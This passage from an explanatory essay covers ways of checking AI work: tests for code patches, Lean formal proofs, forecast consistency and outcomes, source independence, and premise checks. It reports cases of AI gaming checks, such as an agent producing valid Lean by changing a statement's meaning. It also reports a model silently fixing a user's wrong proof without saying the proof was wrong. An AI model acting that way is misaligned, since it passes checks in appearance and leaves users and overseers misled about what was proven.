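The new tests may also have rejected some valid patches. A language model wrote them while it could see the developers' fix, although Yu and colleagues had it rewrite tests that depended too closely on that fix. They also had three language models vote on whether alternative patches were equivalent to the fix, so agreement among models influenced which tests they added. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which differed in their code from the developers' versions. A test that requires details of the developers' version could reject such patches.

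Tests can also be quite reliable. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports on 216 patches that had passed a benchmark's tests but differed from the known solution. When the researchers submitted them to the programming site LeetCode, which has fuller hidden tests, only four failed. These were self-contained programming problems, and thorough tests are probably easier to write for those than for a large project.

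A patch that fails a sound test is wrong, but one that passes may still have a fault that nobody has found. *Decided or Open?* (2026) points out that a leaderboard that counts every passing patch as a success therefore reports the score the agent would have if all those patches were correct.

The result also depends on where the test came from. Wu and colleagues warn that a newly generated test can reflect the same misunderstanding that produced a faulty patch. Suppose a model reads the false page and writes a program that calculates the bridge's age, along with a test that expects the answer 94 in 2026. The program passes, while a correct program would return 90 and fail. Wu and colleagues also describe an older case in which the test setup for the programming language PHP used the patched software to help determine whether that software passed its tests.

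### Checking a proof

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write definitions, statements and proofs. Its checker verifies that each step of a proof follows from the rules and earlier results, but someone still has to establish that the formal statement means what its author intended. Lean would also accept a proof that the ferry closed in 1937 from the premises that the bridge opened in 1932 and the ferry closed five years later, whether or not those premises are true.

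In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that 290 of the results came with Lean code, and that in around 38 of these the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One such paper concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. Its code proves a corollary from the paper, which Xena calls impressive in itself, but not the full conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

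A mistake that makes a formal statement false is easier to catch, because nobody can complete a proof of the statement. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem stated for Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. One is faithful, one is false because it allows an empty set, and one is trivially true but unrelated to the theorem. Lean would accept proofs of both the first and the third.

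Real collections of formal problems contain many such mistakes. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that contributors to one collection had fixed 291 statements that did not express the intended problem. In an audit of that collection, *h1* (2026) found a geometry problem whose formal version allowed negative areas and triangles with repeated corners, so proofs of that version did not establish the intended result.

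Some models make these mistakes much more often than others. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but two LLM judges accepted its translations as faithful for only 57.7%. People reviewed the 67 valid translations that the judges rejected and confirmed errors in 54. Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the agent's gain in valid code, but nearly half of that gain consisted of translations the judges rejected. The agent had sometimes got valid Lean by changing what the statement meant.

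Newer models did much better. The judges rejected 54 valid translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Two AI models then reviewed those translations and found real errors in only four, so most of the rejections were the judges' mistakes.

Even a checked proof of a faithful statement doesn't confirm the argument in the accompanying paper. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, in both written and Lean form, that the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two forms in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026). One estimate in the written proof requires four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean estimate requires five and so proves something weaker. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct and don't claim that the written proof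 is wrong, but they say it still needs ordinary peer review.

They also show how a model can turn a wrong argument into a proof that passes a formal check. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, along with a proof that incorrectly factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked the model to translate this proof into Lean, it used the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted the result. The user would learn that the statement was true, but not that their own proof was wrong.

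### Waiting for the outcome

A forecast that the bridge will close for repairs before 2028 can eventually be checked against an outcome that the forecaster couldn't have copied from a web page, though someone still has to record that outcome correctly. The main disadvantage is the delay. A single outcome is also weak evidence of how good a probability was. If the bridge does close, the outcome favors a forecaster who gave a 70% chance over one who gave 50% by only 7 to 5, so a fair comparison needs many questions.

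Checking whether a prediction came true doesn't show whether the explanation that came with it was right. Chacón Sartori had language models improve computer programs by choosing settings for a compiler, the software that turns source code into instructions for a processor. The share of choices that worked was 31 percentage points higher than the share of explanations that were right. In a second task, the models tuned the training of machine learning systems and could observe more of what was happening. There, the explanations were right more often than the choices worked, by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both tasks. These are only two tasks, but the results are a good reason not to treat a successful prediction as proof of the reasoning behind it.

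### Consistent forecasts compared with outcomes

Forecasting also allows a direct test of whether coherence predicts truth. Researchers can measure how consistent a forecaster's probabilities are with one another, then compare this with its accuracy once the outcomes are known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) did this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using forecasters based on eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview.

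They used ten rules of probability. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1. If a forecaster gives p to an event and q to its negation, the violation is

V = −2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

This is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the two forecasts in a certain kind of market. It is 0 when p + q = 1, and about 0.01 when p is 0.5 and q is 0.6.

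Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always gives 50% scores 0.25. For some of the rules, the table shows the correlation between violations and Brier scores across forecasters. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

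| Rule | Questions from prediction sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
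| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule about conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. The rule about negation predicted it on one set, but its correlation with accuracy had the wrong sign on the other. With ten rules and few forecasters, the highest correlation in the table is probably partly due to luck.

Stronger models may also be better at both consistency and forecasting. To gauge this, Paleka and colleagues correlated the same Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general test of knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 for the prediction sites and 0.38 for the news questions, not far below the combined figures in the table. A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical sampling, had higher correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66.

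Consistency can therefore help identify good forecasters, but making a forecaster more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to reduce violations of particular rules. The forecasts became more consistent on those rules, but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster that gives 50% to everything satisfies seven of the ten rules perfectly without knowing anything about the events.

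Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested several ways to correct a stronger forecaster, GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. For each question, they generated related questions, collected forecasts for all of them and reconciled the results. The table shows the changes on questions from May to July 2026. The violations in the last column concern sets of outcomes whose probabilities should add up to 1.

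| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask a language model with no extra training to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts for the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

The first two methods both removed every violation, but one slightly improved accuracy and the other reduced it. Averaging ten forecasts left more than half of the violations, yet improved accuracy more than either method. The best method learned partly from the outcomes of earlier questions, so its gain didn't come from consistency alone. It also needed the forecaster's reasoning, which includes evidence from the news searches that the probabilities don't show. Without that reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%.

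Training on outcomes can itself make forecasts more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on forecasting questions reduced consistency violations by 15% overall on Paleka and colleagues' first measure, but made forecasts for events and their negations less consistent with each other.

Consistency scores become less useful for comparing models when nearly all of them do well. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models had excellent scores on two consistency measures, one of which tested whether they gave lower probabilities to higher price thresholds. Harder rules may still distinguish the models. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028, so anyone can score a forecaster's consistency now and compare the result with the outcomes later.

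### Sources that did not copy one another

People can check a claim about a past event, such as a bridge opening, by looking for other records of it, since they can't wait for the outcome. A second source helps if it would probably have given a different answer had the first one been wrong. A source that copied the first adds nothing by agreeing with it, as with witnesses who all repeat one web page.

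A second language model isn't an independent source in this sense, since Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found correlated errors across model families. Retrieved passages can also repeat one another. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found that for 102 of 196 questions about long documents, two or more of the 15 candidate passages supported the same fact. This repetition occurred within documents rather than through separate sites copying each other, but in either case a system that counted each passage as independent evidence would overstate the support for the fact.

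Tracing a document's origin means asking where its author got the information. If three pages about the bridge all cite the same guidebook, they count as one source. A newspaper report from the opening day and the city's toll accounts would count as two, because they were made separately and at the time. Citations in a chatbot's answer help only partly, since they identify a page but not where that page got its information. When several retrieved pages contain the same fact, the answer may not have depended on the cited one.

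Tracing can't settle everything, because authors often omit their sources, and two careful records can share an error if both relied on the same official announcement. Tracing also takes time, which is easier to justify for a drug dose than for the age of a bridge.

### Checking premises before answering

A system can also check a question before answering it. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025) describes a method that translates the question into a logical form, searches a knowledge graph (a database of facts and the relations between them) and uses a language model to check whether the question contains a false premise. It then passes the result to the model that answers. For the bridge, that model could receive a warning that the database gives 1936 before it starts to explain what happened in 1932.

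This check adds a search and at least one model call to every question, and the database becomes part of the context for the final answer. If the database has copied the year from the false page, the check will confirm the error.

Identifying the disputed premise before deciding helped raise Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on altered passages by 15 points. But even with web search, Gemini 3 Flash accepted fewer than a third of the true presuppositions about cancer. A developer should therefore test the premise checker too, pairing both true and false premises with both correct and incorrect records.

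Developers can use quick checks to choose where to run slower ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers about bridges, and 50 of those answers repeat a wrong year from a page. Looking up every bridge in city records would take 1,000 searches, or 20 for each error found. Suppose the developer instead looks up only the 100 answers where the page and the model's memory differ, and 30 of these are wrong. That takes about three searches per error but leaves 20 errors among the 900 answers where the two match. The developer could estimate how many errors remain by looking up a random sample of those 900.
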